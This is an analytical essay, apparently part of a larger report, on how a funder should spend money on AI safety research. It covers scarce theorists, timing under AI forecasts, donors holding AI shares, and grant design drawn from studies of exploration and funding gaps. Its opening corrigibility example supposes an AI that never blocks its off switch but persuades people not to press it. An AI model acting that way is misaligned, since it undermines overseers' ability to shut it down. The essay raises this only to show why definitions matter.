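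Proving theorems is only part of the work, however. Resolution, which is betting heavily on automation, says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. For example, a team could define corrigibility to mean that an agent never blocks its off switch, and an AI could correctly prove that a certain design has this property. But the agent might still persuade people not to press the switch. Someone has to notice that the definition leaves this out, because a proof checker can't tell whether a definition is adequate.

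Suppose a theorist spends half the working year on proofs and the rest on definitions and connecting the theory to real systems. If AI cuts the time for proofs by 90 percent, each idea takes 55 percent as long, so the theorist can test about 1.8 times as many ideas. Even if proofs were free and instant, the theorist could test only twice as many.

Whether this lowers the cost per idea depends on the price of the AI. If a theorist costs $400,000 a year and tests one idea, adding $100,000 of AI lowers the cost per idea to $275,000. Adding $600,000 of AI, OpenAI's median, raises it to $550,000. A funder with little money and many theorists should avoid spending that much on AI, but one with plenty of money and few theorists might still do it, because each theorist would test 80 percent more ideas.

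AI may therefore make senior researchers more valuable for now, since they judge what the agents should work on. The managers that MATS Research interviewed found that senior engineers use coding agents much better than juniors, who often accept bad code. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Hiring fewer juniors would ease the shortage of supervisors, but it would also leave fewer people learning to become senior researchers. If AI also learns to choose good definitions, the shortage of theorists could end suddenly.

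Access to the best AI models could also be a problem. Resolution predicts that some of them will be kept from wide release for long periods, and that AI companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that lack strong security. A small theory team may then need engineers and secure computers before it can buy the AI labour it wants.

### Checks a funder can run

The example funder can find out what is scarce among the teams it might support without settling these arguments for the whole field. It should check separately for junior staff, senior theorists and grantmakers.

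1. **Look at vacancies and bank balances.** If a senior post has been open for nine months at a team with two years of money in reserve, people are scarce. If good candidates turned the job down because of the salary, more money would help.
2. **Reassess some rejected proposals.** The funder could pick 20 at random from those that passed the first screening and pay outside reviewers to study them carefully. If eight are good enough and earlier reviewers agreed, money was short. If eight are good enough and nobody had read them properly, grantmakers were. If only one is, the field needs better proposals.
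3. **Test higher pay.** Several grantees could advertise senior posts at 20 percent above their usual salary. If 10 percent more qualified people apply, e is about 0.5. If half of the extra applicants already work at other safety organisations, the figure for the field is about 0.25, and doubling its budget would add only 15 percent more people. A few job adverts give a very rough estimate, but even that would be better than a guess.
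4. **Try part-time grantmakers.** Two experienced researchers could each get $1 million to give away. After a year, reviewers who don't know who made which grant could compare their choices with those of full-time staff. If the choices are equally good, the funder can fix a shortage of grantmakers cheaply.
5. **Let a team choose.** The funder could offer the corrigibility team $500,000 to spend on a senior theorist, on junior staff or on AI. If the team chooses the theorist and still hasn't found one a year later, the funder should spend its next $500,000 on recruitment and training instead of giving the team a larger grant.

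## Deciding how much to spend now and how much later

If the corrigibility team can't find a theorist this year, the example funder can invest the $500,000 and offer it again later. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, the funder's whole $500 million would grow to about $814 million in ten years. But the research only helps if researchers finish it and developers adopt it before anyone builds the AI it was meant for. So how fast the funder should spend depends on how long research takes to become useful and how soon that AI will be built.

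### How long research takes to become useful

Most studies of this delay come from medicine, where people often say that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers and found that few were comparable, because they timed different things from different starting points. Three separate estimates came to 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that they measured different parts of the process.

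An average delay also leaves out research that nobody ever uses. According to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, only 25 percent of prominent basic discoveries with clear medical potential had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. For discoveries that were eventually used, the first highly cited study in humans came a median of 24 years later.

Computing is a closer comparison because it doesn't need trials on patients, but it can also be slow. The US National Academies' *Key Lessons About the Nature of Research* describes a "long, unpredictable incubation period" for new information technology. The Academies also trace some billion-dollar computing industries to university research done decades earlier.

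The European Research Council found a much shorter delay when it examined 6,671 projects it had funded between 2007 and 2016. On average, 3.7 years passed before a patent application cited the new research, according to Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023). That figure probably understates the time to practical use, because recent papers hadn't had time to collect late citations, 60 percent of the projects had no patent citations, and a patent application can come years before a working product.

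AI companies can change how they train a model within months, so they might adopt a good theory of corrigibility quickly, but somebody has to develop it first. Going from the first grant to practical use in three years would be fast, and ten years wouldn't be surprising.

### The odds of finishing in time

The simplest way to include a deadline is to assume that advanced AI has the same chance of arriving every year. If the median arrival is m years away, meaning that it has a 50 percent chance of coming sooner, then

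chance that AI hasn't arrived after t years = 2^(−t/m)

If the median is 5 years, a 10-year programme finishes in time with probability 2^(−10/5), or 25 percent. The table gives the probability for other medians and the return that savings would need to earn to make up for starting a year later.

| Median arrival | 3-year programme finishes in time | 10-year programme finishes in time | Chance of arrival each year | Return needed to justify waiting a year |
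|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 years | 66% | 25% | 13% | 15% |
| 14 years | 86% | 61% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 30 years | 93% | 79% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A year's delay reduces the chances of long and short programmes by the same proportion. With a 5-year median, starting a year late cuts the 10-year programme's chance from 25 to 22 percent and the 3-year programme's from 66 to 57 percent, a relative loss of 13 percent in both cases. So a programme's length affects whether it is worth funding at all but, on these assumptions, not how urgently to start it.

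The required return is a good guide for a small funder because its grants barely change the value of the next dollar. If the funder earns 5 percent a year, it should spend quickly when the median is 5 years, but it gains or loses almost nothing by waiting when the median is 14 years.

A funder that supplies most of the money for a kind of research has to spread its spending over time, because each extra dollar it spends in a given year achieves less. Under the logarithmic rule, it should spend a share of its remaining capital each year equal to the chance of arrival that year. For the example funder, that means about $65 million in the first year if the median arrival time is 5 years, and $24 million if it is 14 years. The investment return doesn't affect this share, because a higher return gives the funder more money later but makes each later dollar achieve less, and under the logarithmic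 rule the two effects cancel exactly.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The forecasts vary widely. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given only a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace those researchers would arrive before 2029.

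In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, which corresponds to the 14-year row. But Erdil also gave a chance of about 20 percent that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

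The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the median is roughly 2057, about 30 years away.

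Part of the spread comes from different definitions. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could be dangerous well before it meets that standard. The survey also came before the news that led Lifland and colleagues to change their estimates.

Recent forecasting errors give some reason to discount the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But a forecaster who was wrong about those 18 months could still be right that the last steps to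 full automation will take decades.

With this much disagreement, a funder shouldn't plan around a single date. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, but an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. A model with the same chance of arrival every year can't reproduce a range that wide. With a 12-year median, it leaves a 10 percent chance that transformative AI takes more than 40 years, while Ord gives a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 100.

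Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps around 80 percent of its value. He thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or longer. A funder that considers the 5-year and 14-year medians equally likely would give a 10-year programme a 43 percent chance of finishing in time. That roughly halves the value of a good programme, a smaller correction than many of those for estimation error.

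### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most detailed model of this decision. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder divides its capital between research, influence over how companies develop AI, and savings.

The model tracks three stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time. Money grows with interest and falls with spending. Research grows when the funder pays for it, but 3 percent of it goes out of date each year:

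yearly change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling spending produces only 23 percent more new research, so spending steadily works much better than spending everything at once. Influence follows a similar equation but fades faster, with half of it gone in about 2.8 years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for AI companies' attention.

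Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S. The chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. It is almost flat when preparedness is low, steepest at S₀, where the chance is 50 percent, and flat again near the top. The number l sets how steep it is. The model then averages this chance over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probability, and a computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest average.

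Users can also add a warning period, in which the funder learns that AGI is close and spends much faster. The main results leave this out. A six-month warning in which the funder could spend 10 percent of its money improved the outcome by 36 percent, and a one-year warning with 20 percent improved it by 56 percent. Adding a warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, although one might expect it to favour saving.

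The table shows the best average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The percentages in the first column are the chances of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The example funder, with $500 million, would spend $60 million in the first year in the middle case and $175 million in the case of a hard problem with a 2030 median.

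Because of the S-shaped curve, greater difficulty raises the best spending rate in the 2030 column and lowers it in the others. When safety is hard, the field starts on the flat part at the bottom of the curve, where a little more research barely helps. A funder with decades available can save until it can afford to reach the steep part, but one with eight years has to spend as fast as it usefully can.

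These columns need careful reading in late 2026 because the median dates are closer than when Cook and Corlouer wrote. The 2030 median was eight years away then, so someone who now expects AI in about 5 years has less time than their shortest case allowed. Someone with Erdil's 2040 median has 14 years, four fewer than in the middle column.

### How far to trust the spending rates

When Cook and Corlouer replaced most of their best guesses with ranges and looked for a spending schedule that worked well across them, the best fixed rate fell to 4–6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. This analysis used few simulations and allowed for a warning period, but it is a better guide for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is. These rates are still higher than the field's 2022 spending rate, which Cook and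 Corlouer thought was at most 3 percent.

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes choosing some of them. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is that it barely accounts for research by anyone else. If universities and AI companies do most of the research, the funder's schedule matters much less. The model also leaves out the possibility that influence could delay AGI, and it assigns no value to money left over afterwards.

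Their assumptions about money soon became outdated. They assumed that $4 billion was available for AI risk and would grow at 20 percent a year before slowing to 8.5 percent. They based the $4 billion on the wealth of the effective altruism community, but more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. When they assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what the field was spending.

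How much the spending schedule matters depends on when AI is expected and how hard the safety problem is. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule improved the outcome by 39 percent with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but by less than 2 percent with a 2050 median and a hard problem. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), Cook found that a funder who went from near certainty in a 2039 median to being convinced of 2027 could gain 40 percent by changing its schedule, while a funder who moved the other way could gain 20 percent. Shifting less than 10 percentage points of probability between the two medians made almost no difference. The example funder therefore needs to know whether AI is likely within five years or within thirty, but doesn't need to settle whether 2030 or 2032 is the better estimate.

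### The case for patience

Michael Dickens's earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, produced much lower spending rates. With a median AI timeline of 2050, the best rate peaked at about 3 percent of capital a year. With a median ten years away, it was 5 percent. Cook and Corlouer found 25 to 35 percent for a median eight years away.

Much of the difference comes from what happens to leftover money. In Dickens's model, a funder that survives the arrival of AGI can spend its remaining capital on other good things, so each dollar of research has to do more good than that later spending would. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, and its best schedule spent far more each decade, sometimes everything. Dickens also assumed that any amount of money can be turned into research instantly, which removes most of the disadvantage of waiting. The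 example funder's $500 million is for AI safety, so it has little reason to save money for after AGI arrives unless it expects safety research to be useful then too.

The economist Philip Trammell makes a more general argument for waiting in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021). He studied what happens when patient donors, who care about people a century from now almost as much as people today, support the same cause as impatient donors, who want results soon. In the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors spend nothing later. The impatient donors are already paying for the early work, so the patient ones do better to invest and take over when that money runs out. Trammell found that a patient donor with a tiny share of the total money can do far better this way than by spending at a compromise rate.

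The example funder has a small share of the total and Coefficient Giving is spending heavily now, which seems to favor waiting, but only if the cause remains open to influence. Invested at 5 percent for 100 years, $500 million would become about $66 billion. If the median arrival of AI is 14 years away and the chance of arrival is the same each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived by then is only 0.7 percent. In expectation, the fund would have about $465 million for research that could still matter, slightly less than it started with. With a 5-year median, it would have about $63,000.

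A donor can care equally about every generation and still want to spend quickly, because the chance to help later generations may end soon. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which argues for investing before giving, concedes that nobody has a simple model or good data on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

### Organisations need time to grow

Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons in September 2026 for spending faster. Its staff had come to expect transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI companies' revenue and the staff's own daily use of AI. They also expected new donors and wanted the field to be ready for them. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient argued that a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

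Starting later can greatly reduce how much research a team does by a given date. For example, a team of 10 researchers that grows by 50 percent a year will do about 132 researcher-years of work over five years. If it starts two years late, it will do only about 48 by the same date. Doubling its budget won't close the gap if it can't train and supervise people any faster, and senior researchers are already scarce.

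Coefficient's argument is strongest for organisations that will use the time to grow. For example, its $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI covers three years and will help Epoch roughly triple its capacity. The argument is weaker for a theorist who wants to work alone on one problem. Also, if the expected donors never come, AI safety research could repeat what happened to American medical research after 2003.

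A funder can commit money before paying it out. The example funder could promise a team $30 million over three years and invest the later payments until they are due. The team could hire people with confidence, and the funder would keep most of the return. But the funder could no longer spend that money on something better.

Coefficient is also hedging against uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. One of its teams plans for arrival within the next few years, while the others cover a range of dates. Coefficient believes most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer.

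### Waiting for AI to do the research

The strongest reason to hold money back is that AI may soon do the same research for much less money. If the median estimate of the time left is five years, a programme that waits two years keeps 76 percent of its chance of finishing in time. If savings earn 5 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as each dollar buys at least 20 percent more research after those two years. That seems easy to reach, given that OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours between March and October 2026. If the cost of research halved in two years, waiting would produce about 1.7 times as much useful work per dollar.

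In a 2014 essay on the timing of labour, Ord made a broader version of this argument. People see distant problems poorly, so early researchers may work on the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later. He recommended putting more effort into building skills and recruiting people over the next decade, which ended in 2024, and saving most direct research for the decades after that.

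Waiting is risky because AI that makes safety research very cheap may arrive at the same time as the danger. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 and think it could do all other white-collar work within months. A funder might then have almost no time to use the cheap research. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling spending during a warning period would produce only about 4 percent more research. They expected that only a few people, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the necessary access.

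Some steps also have to follow others. Researchers developing a theory of corrigibility might need two years to settle on a definition, two years to do the proofs and a year to test the theory on real models. If AI cut the proofs to a month, the programme would still take just over three years. A team that settled the definition now and waited for AI to do the proofs could finish about a year after good AI mathematicians became available.

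Ord calls this "serial depth", and compares it to building a skyscraper one storey at a time. He was less certain of this reason for starting early than of his others, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Covid vaccines are a useful comparison. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked in 2020 how scientists could cut the usual 17 years between research and application to 17 months. They took less than a year, but researchers had already been working on messenger RNA for decades, and no amount of funding in 2020 could have replaced that earlier work.

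The funder should delay spending on work that AI will soon do cheaply, and pay now for work that AI will need as a starting point. For the corrigibility team, that means spending on definitions and senior theorists this year and holding back some of the budget for proofs later. How much to hold back is a guess. But AI already proves hard theorems, so a team that wants $5 million now to pay people to write routine proofs should have to explain why it can't use AI.

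Ord added another reason to start early, which came from Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra year of work will matter more than if it arrives late, when many others will have joined the field. A funder should therefore spend faster than the odds of an early arrival alone would justify.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

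The example funder can hold a mix of investments, but many future donors will hold mostly shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. TNW stresses that the projected $37–40 billion a year in new giving depends on the two companies going public. Those donors may be unable to give much until they can sell their shares, and may want to wait if they expect the price to keep rising.

Waiting is less attractive than a rising share price makes it look, because other donors will get rich at the same time. Under the logarithmic rule, if AI shares triple and the field's funding triples with them, the next dollar does a third as much good. A donor who waited then has three times the money but does only as much good as before, and has lost time. The same is true if shares and funding both fall by 60 percent, because the next dollar does 2.5 times as much good but the donor has only 40 percent of the money left.

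AI shares will probably rise most if powerful AI is close, so donors who hold them may be richest when researchers have the least time to use the money. A donor who wants to support ten-year theory programmes should therefore sell some shares as soon as possible, even if that means missing later gains.

A funder whose wealth doesn't depend on AI shares has a better reason to keep a reserve. Its dollars would be worth 2.5 times as much after a crash and a third as much after a boom. Ignoring the lost time, saving a dollar is better than spending it today if the chance of a crash is above 31 percent. If a saved dollar would be worthless after a boom, that threshold would rise to 40 percent. A crash would probably also mean that AI was further away, leaving more time for slow research.

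These figures assume that all of the field's money rises and falls with AI shares, which isn't yet true. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, mostly from the Facebook fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna, according to TNW. Facebook's parent company, Meta, invests heavily in AI, so that fortune is only partly protected from a crash in AI shares. The field's exposure will grow as money from Anthropic and OpenAI shareholders arrives.

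Donors with AI shares can protect their grantees by selling enough to cover a whole grant when they approve it. A team that hires five theorists on the promise of three annual payments could lose them all if the shares fall after the first payment. The example funder could also pay such a team now, with the donor agreeing to take over the grant after a listing. If the listing never happened, the funder would have to pay for the remaining years or let the team close, so it should only do this for research it would be willing to fund alone.

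## Choosing between grants to people and to projects, and how much failure to tolerate

Even with all three annual payments secure, the five theorists need to know what happens if their first year produces nothing. If the funder can stop paying then, the theorists have a good reason to spend the year on something safe, such as extending a published theorem, which would give the funder a productive year but no theory of corrigibility.

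Economists call trying an untested method exploration and using one known to work exploitation. A grant to a person leaves the researcher free to explore, but that freedom is of little use if one bad year ends the funding.

### Manso's theory

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out how to pay someone to explore. In the model, an employer hires someone for two periods, each ending in success or failure. The employee can use a known method, try a new one or do nothing. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show it is better than the known one. After a failure, the employee can go back to the known method.

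Suppose a researcher has a known method that succeeds 60 percent of the time each year. A new method has a 40 percent chance of always working and otherwise never works, and a year is long enough to find out. Over a three-year grant, exploring has two possible results:

- If the new method works, the researcher has three successes, which contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.
- If it doesn't, the researcher loses a year and then uses the known method for two, which contributes 0.6 × (2 × 0.6) = 0.72.

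Exploring therefore yields 1.92 successes on average, while the known method yields 3 × 0.6 = 1.80. The table repeats the calculation for other grants. The last column shows the probability of the new method working at which exploring would break even.

| Grant | Exploring | Known method | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.40 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Two years | 1.16 | 1.20 | 43% |
| Three years | 1.92 | 1.80 | 33% |
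| Five years | 3.44 | 3.00 | 23% |
| Three years, but a failed first year ends it | 1.20 | 1.32 | 44% |
| The same, with one year of wind-down money | 1.56 | 1.56 | 40% |

Longer grants favour exploring because the researcher has more years to use a good discovery. Ending the grant after a failed first year removes this advantage and makes a three-year grant slightly worse for exploration than a two-year one. A year of wind-down money makes the two choices equal.

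These break-even chances are far above the corrigibility programme's 2 percent, but the example treats all successes as equally valuable. If each success with the new method were worth ten ordinary ones, the break-even chance for exploring would be about 2 percent over three years, or 4.4 percent if a failed first year ended the grant. The researcher will consider the size of a success only if the funder does, so a funder that counts papers will get the known method.

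Manso also found that the order of successes and failures should affect pay. In the example, a researcher who uses the known method for two years has a 24 percent chance of a success followed by a failure. A researcher who explores never gets that result, because the new method works either every time or not at all. Two failures in a row happen to 24 percent of explorers but only 16 percent of those who stay with the known method. An employer who wants exploration may therefore pay more to someone who failed twice than to someone who succeeded and then failed.

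A foundation would struggle to defend that to its board, since someone who did no work would also have failed twice. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) modelled this problem in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a failed project was a bold attempt or a lazy one, so rewards that make scientists work hard also discourage them from taking risks. Manso's answer is to forgive early failure and pay well for late success, which someone who does nothing is unlikely to achieve.

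The theory allows for ending some grants. The threat of losing the money stops people from slacking, but it also pushes them towards the known method, and Manso found that either effect can be larger. The case for patience is stronger for researchers who would work hard anyway, because there is less slacking to prevent.

### The lemonade experiment

Two years later, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory in a laboratory. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon in each round. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried selling anywhere else. The best location was the school, but only with a very different recipe, so someone who moved there and changed nothing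 else would do badly at first.

The experimenters randomly assigned each person to one of several pay schemes. The table shows how often people tried other locations in the first ten rounds and how many were selling at the school in the last round.

| Pay scheme | Early choices outside the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
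| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but low early profits end the game | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a payment to anyone whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

People did best when early failure did not reduce their pay and late success was well rewarded. People paid this way also earned the highest average profits, 111 units a round, compared with 102 for those on a fixed wage and 96 for those who received half of all profits, although they were paid less than either group.

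The fixed wage most closely matches the idea that a funder should find talented people and leave them alone. It did better than ordinary performance pay but worse than the scheme that rewarded late success by basing pay on the last ten rounds. People on a fixed wage were free to explore but did so less carefully. Only 55 percent kept good track of their choices and profits, compared with 82 percent of those rewarded for late success.

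The threat of ending the game removed most of the benefit of forgiving early failure, and paying people whose game ended early restored some of it. The evidence that the payment helped is weaker than the table suggests, because the figures of 45 and 65 percent leave out everyone whose game ended after ten rounds. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location choices, the payment's effect was no longer statistically significant.

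The experiment is good evidence that pay schemes can change how much people explore, but a funder can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be in real research. The volunteers played for about an hour, for an average of $24, in a game designed to have a better answer to find. A theorist may explore for five years and find that no better answer exists.

### The Howard Hughes study

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) is the best-known evidence from real science. It compares biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with those who had grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

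HHMI appointed its investigators for five years at the time and urged them to take risks. The first review was fairly lenient, and anyone who failed a review got two more years of support. In the worked example, two years of wind-down money would remove the penalty for a failed first year. The standard NIH grant, the R01, paid for more specific aims over three to five years and stopped at once if the scientist didn't win a renewal. According to the science blog Nintil, HHMI renews more than 80 percent of its investigators, while R01 renewal rates start at about 30 percent.

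The economists tracked the work, through 2006, of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them mainly with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. The HHMI scientists already had stronger records, so a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of HHMI's support.

Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They first estimated how likely each scientist was to receive an HHMI appointment, using facts such as career age, NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers from the scientist's own laboratory. They gave more weight to prizewinners who looked like HHMI appointees. Then they compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, instead of comparing its level. They estimated that:

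- HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than they would have otherwise.
- They published 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations.
- They also published 35 percent more failures, meaning papers with fewer citations (adjusted for age) than their own least-cited work from before the appointment.
- They took up newer topics and changed topics more often, judging by the keywords on their papers, and a wider range of journals cited them.

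The rise in failures fits the theory well. If HHMI had only picked rising stars, we would expect more successes but not more failures. However, HHMI's judges might have been good at spotting people who were about to take more risks anyway.

### How much of the effect came from freedom

In the most detailed critique of the study, Nintil argues that the evidence is too weak for strong conclusions. HHMI interviews its candidates, so its judges can learn things that don't appear in a table of papers and grants. The study's statistical model of who got appointed explained only 16 percent of the variation. If the judges used information missing from the model to pick better scientists, the study's weighting could not correct for it.

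Most of the final gap between the groups existed before HHMI paid anything. HHMI scientists had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the prizewinners before their appointments, and about 2.7 times as many by the end of their careers.

Meanwhile, the prizewinners' output of top papers fell. Nintil compares them to fund managers who have had five good years. Some are skilled, while others were lucky and tend to do worse afterwards. If the prizewinners included more lucky researchers than the HHMI group did, their decline would create a difference that looked like an effect of HHMI funding.

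The 96 percent figure comes from the more elaborate of two estimates, which is more sensitive to trends that began before the appointments. The simpler estimate is 43 percent. A funder should use the lower figure, though even that includes the effect of any strengths the judges saw in the researchers but the economists couldn't observe.

HHMI's awards are worth around $1 million a year. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) points out that they are larger and longer than NIH grants and have fewer constraints. The study can't show which of these differences mattered. If it was mainly the money, a funder that offered more freedom on the same budget would see little of the benefit.

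Citations are also an imperfect measure of important work, and the results come from a small elite. HHMI supports around 250 investigators at a time, so its 251st choice might be nearly as good, but its 5,000th probably wouldn't be. When the study first appeared in 2009, Azoulay told MIT News that it was not definitive and did not conclude that the NIH should turn itself into HHMI. He said that much of the public benefit of science comes from later refinements, for which shorter and narrower grants work well, and that the right mix of grants was an open question.

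The NIH's Pioneer Award gives scientists about $700,000 a year for five years with few conditions. In an evaluation that Nintil summarises, 94 experts rated papers by the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 and by several comparison groups. They rated the winners' work about as highly as that of HHMI investigators, and above that of similar scientists with ordinary grants. But the same money spent on ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total.

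The Pioneer Award looks expensive for a funder who wants a steady flow of useful results. Total citations are nearly irrelevant to a funder hoping for one major advance, and the evaluation gives no figures for the most-cited work per dollar. In an earlier evaluation, 6 of 21 Pioneers thought their project had failed, which suggests that they had taken real risks. But 80 percent of unsuccessful applicants pursued at least part of their idea anyway, so the award probably added less than the winners' results suggest.

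### Longer grants

Grant length is easier to study than freedom because a funder can lengthen a grant without changing anything else about it. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, most of the researchers who commented on short grants thought that a limit of a few years made long-term research harder. One senior scientist in the Netherlands disagreed, saying that the expectation of new results made people work harder.

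Myers and Tham tested the idea by surveying 4,175 American professors. They offered each a hypothetical grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make to their research. The list included taking more risks and working faster.

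Longer grants led all professors to put less emphasis on speed, but made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. Professors were more likely to expand their existing work with larger grants and to try new directions with smaller ones. These effects were small, since changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 percent changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 to make a grant last a year longer.

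Myers and Tham concluded that the design of a grant affects who applies more than what the winners do. That would explain part of the HHMI results, since a programme known for tolerating failure may attract people who already want to take risks. A funder gets the risky research either way, but it shouldn't expect the offer of two extra years to make a cautious researcher bold.

The survey is limited because its grants were imaginary and only about 3 percent of the professors invited completed it. Professors also have much more security than most AI safety researchers. Grants paid on average only about 16 percent of the respondents' salaries, while an independent theorist may depend on grants for everything and would probably give up more than $50,000 for another year of funding. The result for tenured professors suggests that people take risks when they have both a long grant and a secure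 job, so a funder of independent researchers has to provide both.

### Gaps between grants

The evidence on interrupted funding is stronger, because it compares people whose grants arrived on time with people whose grants arrived late. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) found that laboratories with a delayed NIH renewal cut their spending by half over the period from three months before the delay to a year after it, and by more than 90 percent in the worst month. Most of the savings came from paying staff less.

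*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) uses tax records to track what happened to those staff. It covers only R01 grants that the NIH renewed, over 20 percent of which had a funding gap of more than 30 days. In laboratories that relied on a single R01, a gap raised the chance that someone stopped working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent. Roughly half of these people seem to have left the country permanently. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than similar people whose funding had continued.

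The funding gaps hurt graduate students and postdocs most, and had no detectable effect on whether faculty stayed employed. Staff in laboratories with several R01s were unaffected. Gaps of over 90 days did no more damage than gaps of one to three months, so most of the harm comes from having any gap at all. One laboratory head described a technician who took another job before the money came through.

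All these laboratories eventually got their money, so the NIH lost trained people without saving anything. The example funder can avoid this by deciding on renewals at least six months before a grant ends. It could also promise short-term support to any team whose decision is late. Three months of support would cost $1 million for a team that spends $4 million a year. If the funder later renewed the grant, it could count that money as an advance.

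### Ending projects early

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, takes on projects that will probably fail, but it checks for failure throughout the grant. Its programme directors agree technical milestones with each team and review progress regularly. If a team misses its milestones, the director can revise the plan or end the project before the money runs out.

This fits Manso's theory better than it first appears. In the worked example, the researcher abandons the new method after one failed year, as an ARPA-E director would want. If the researcher learned of the failure only after three years, exploring would yield 1.20 successes instead of 1.92, while the known method yields 1.80. Manso considers timely feedback essential for motivating exploration. Ending the researcher's support along with the failed method is what discourages exploration.

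A funder can therefore end failing projects quickly while continuing to support the people who worked on them. If the corrigibility team finds after a year that its definition leads nowhere, the funder can let the team drop that work and spend the remaining money on another line of research. The team then has no reason to hide the failure. If five people would lose their jobs by reporting it, they might keep a failed project going for years.

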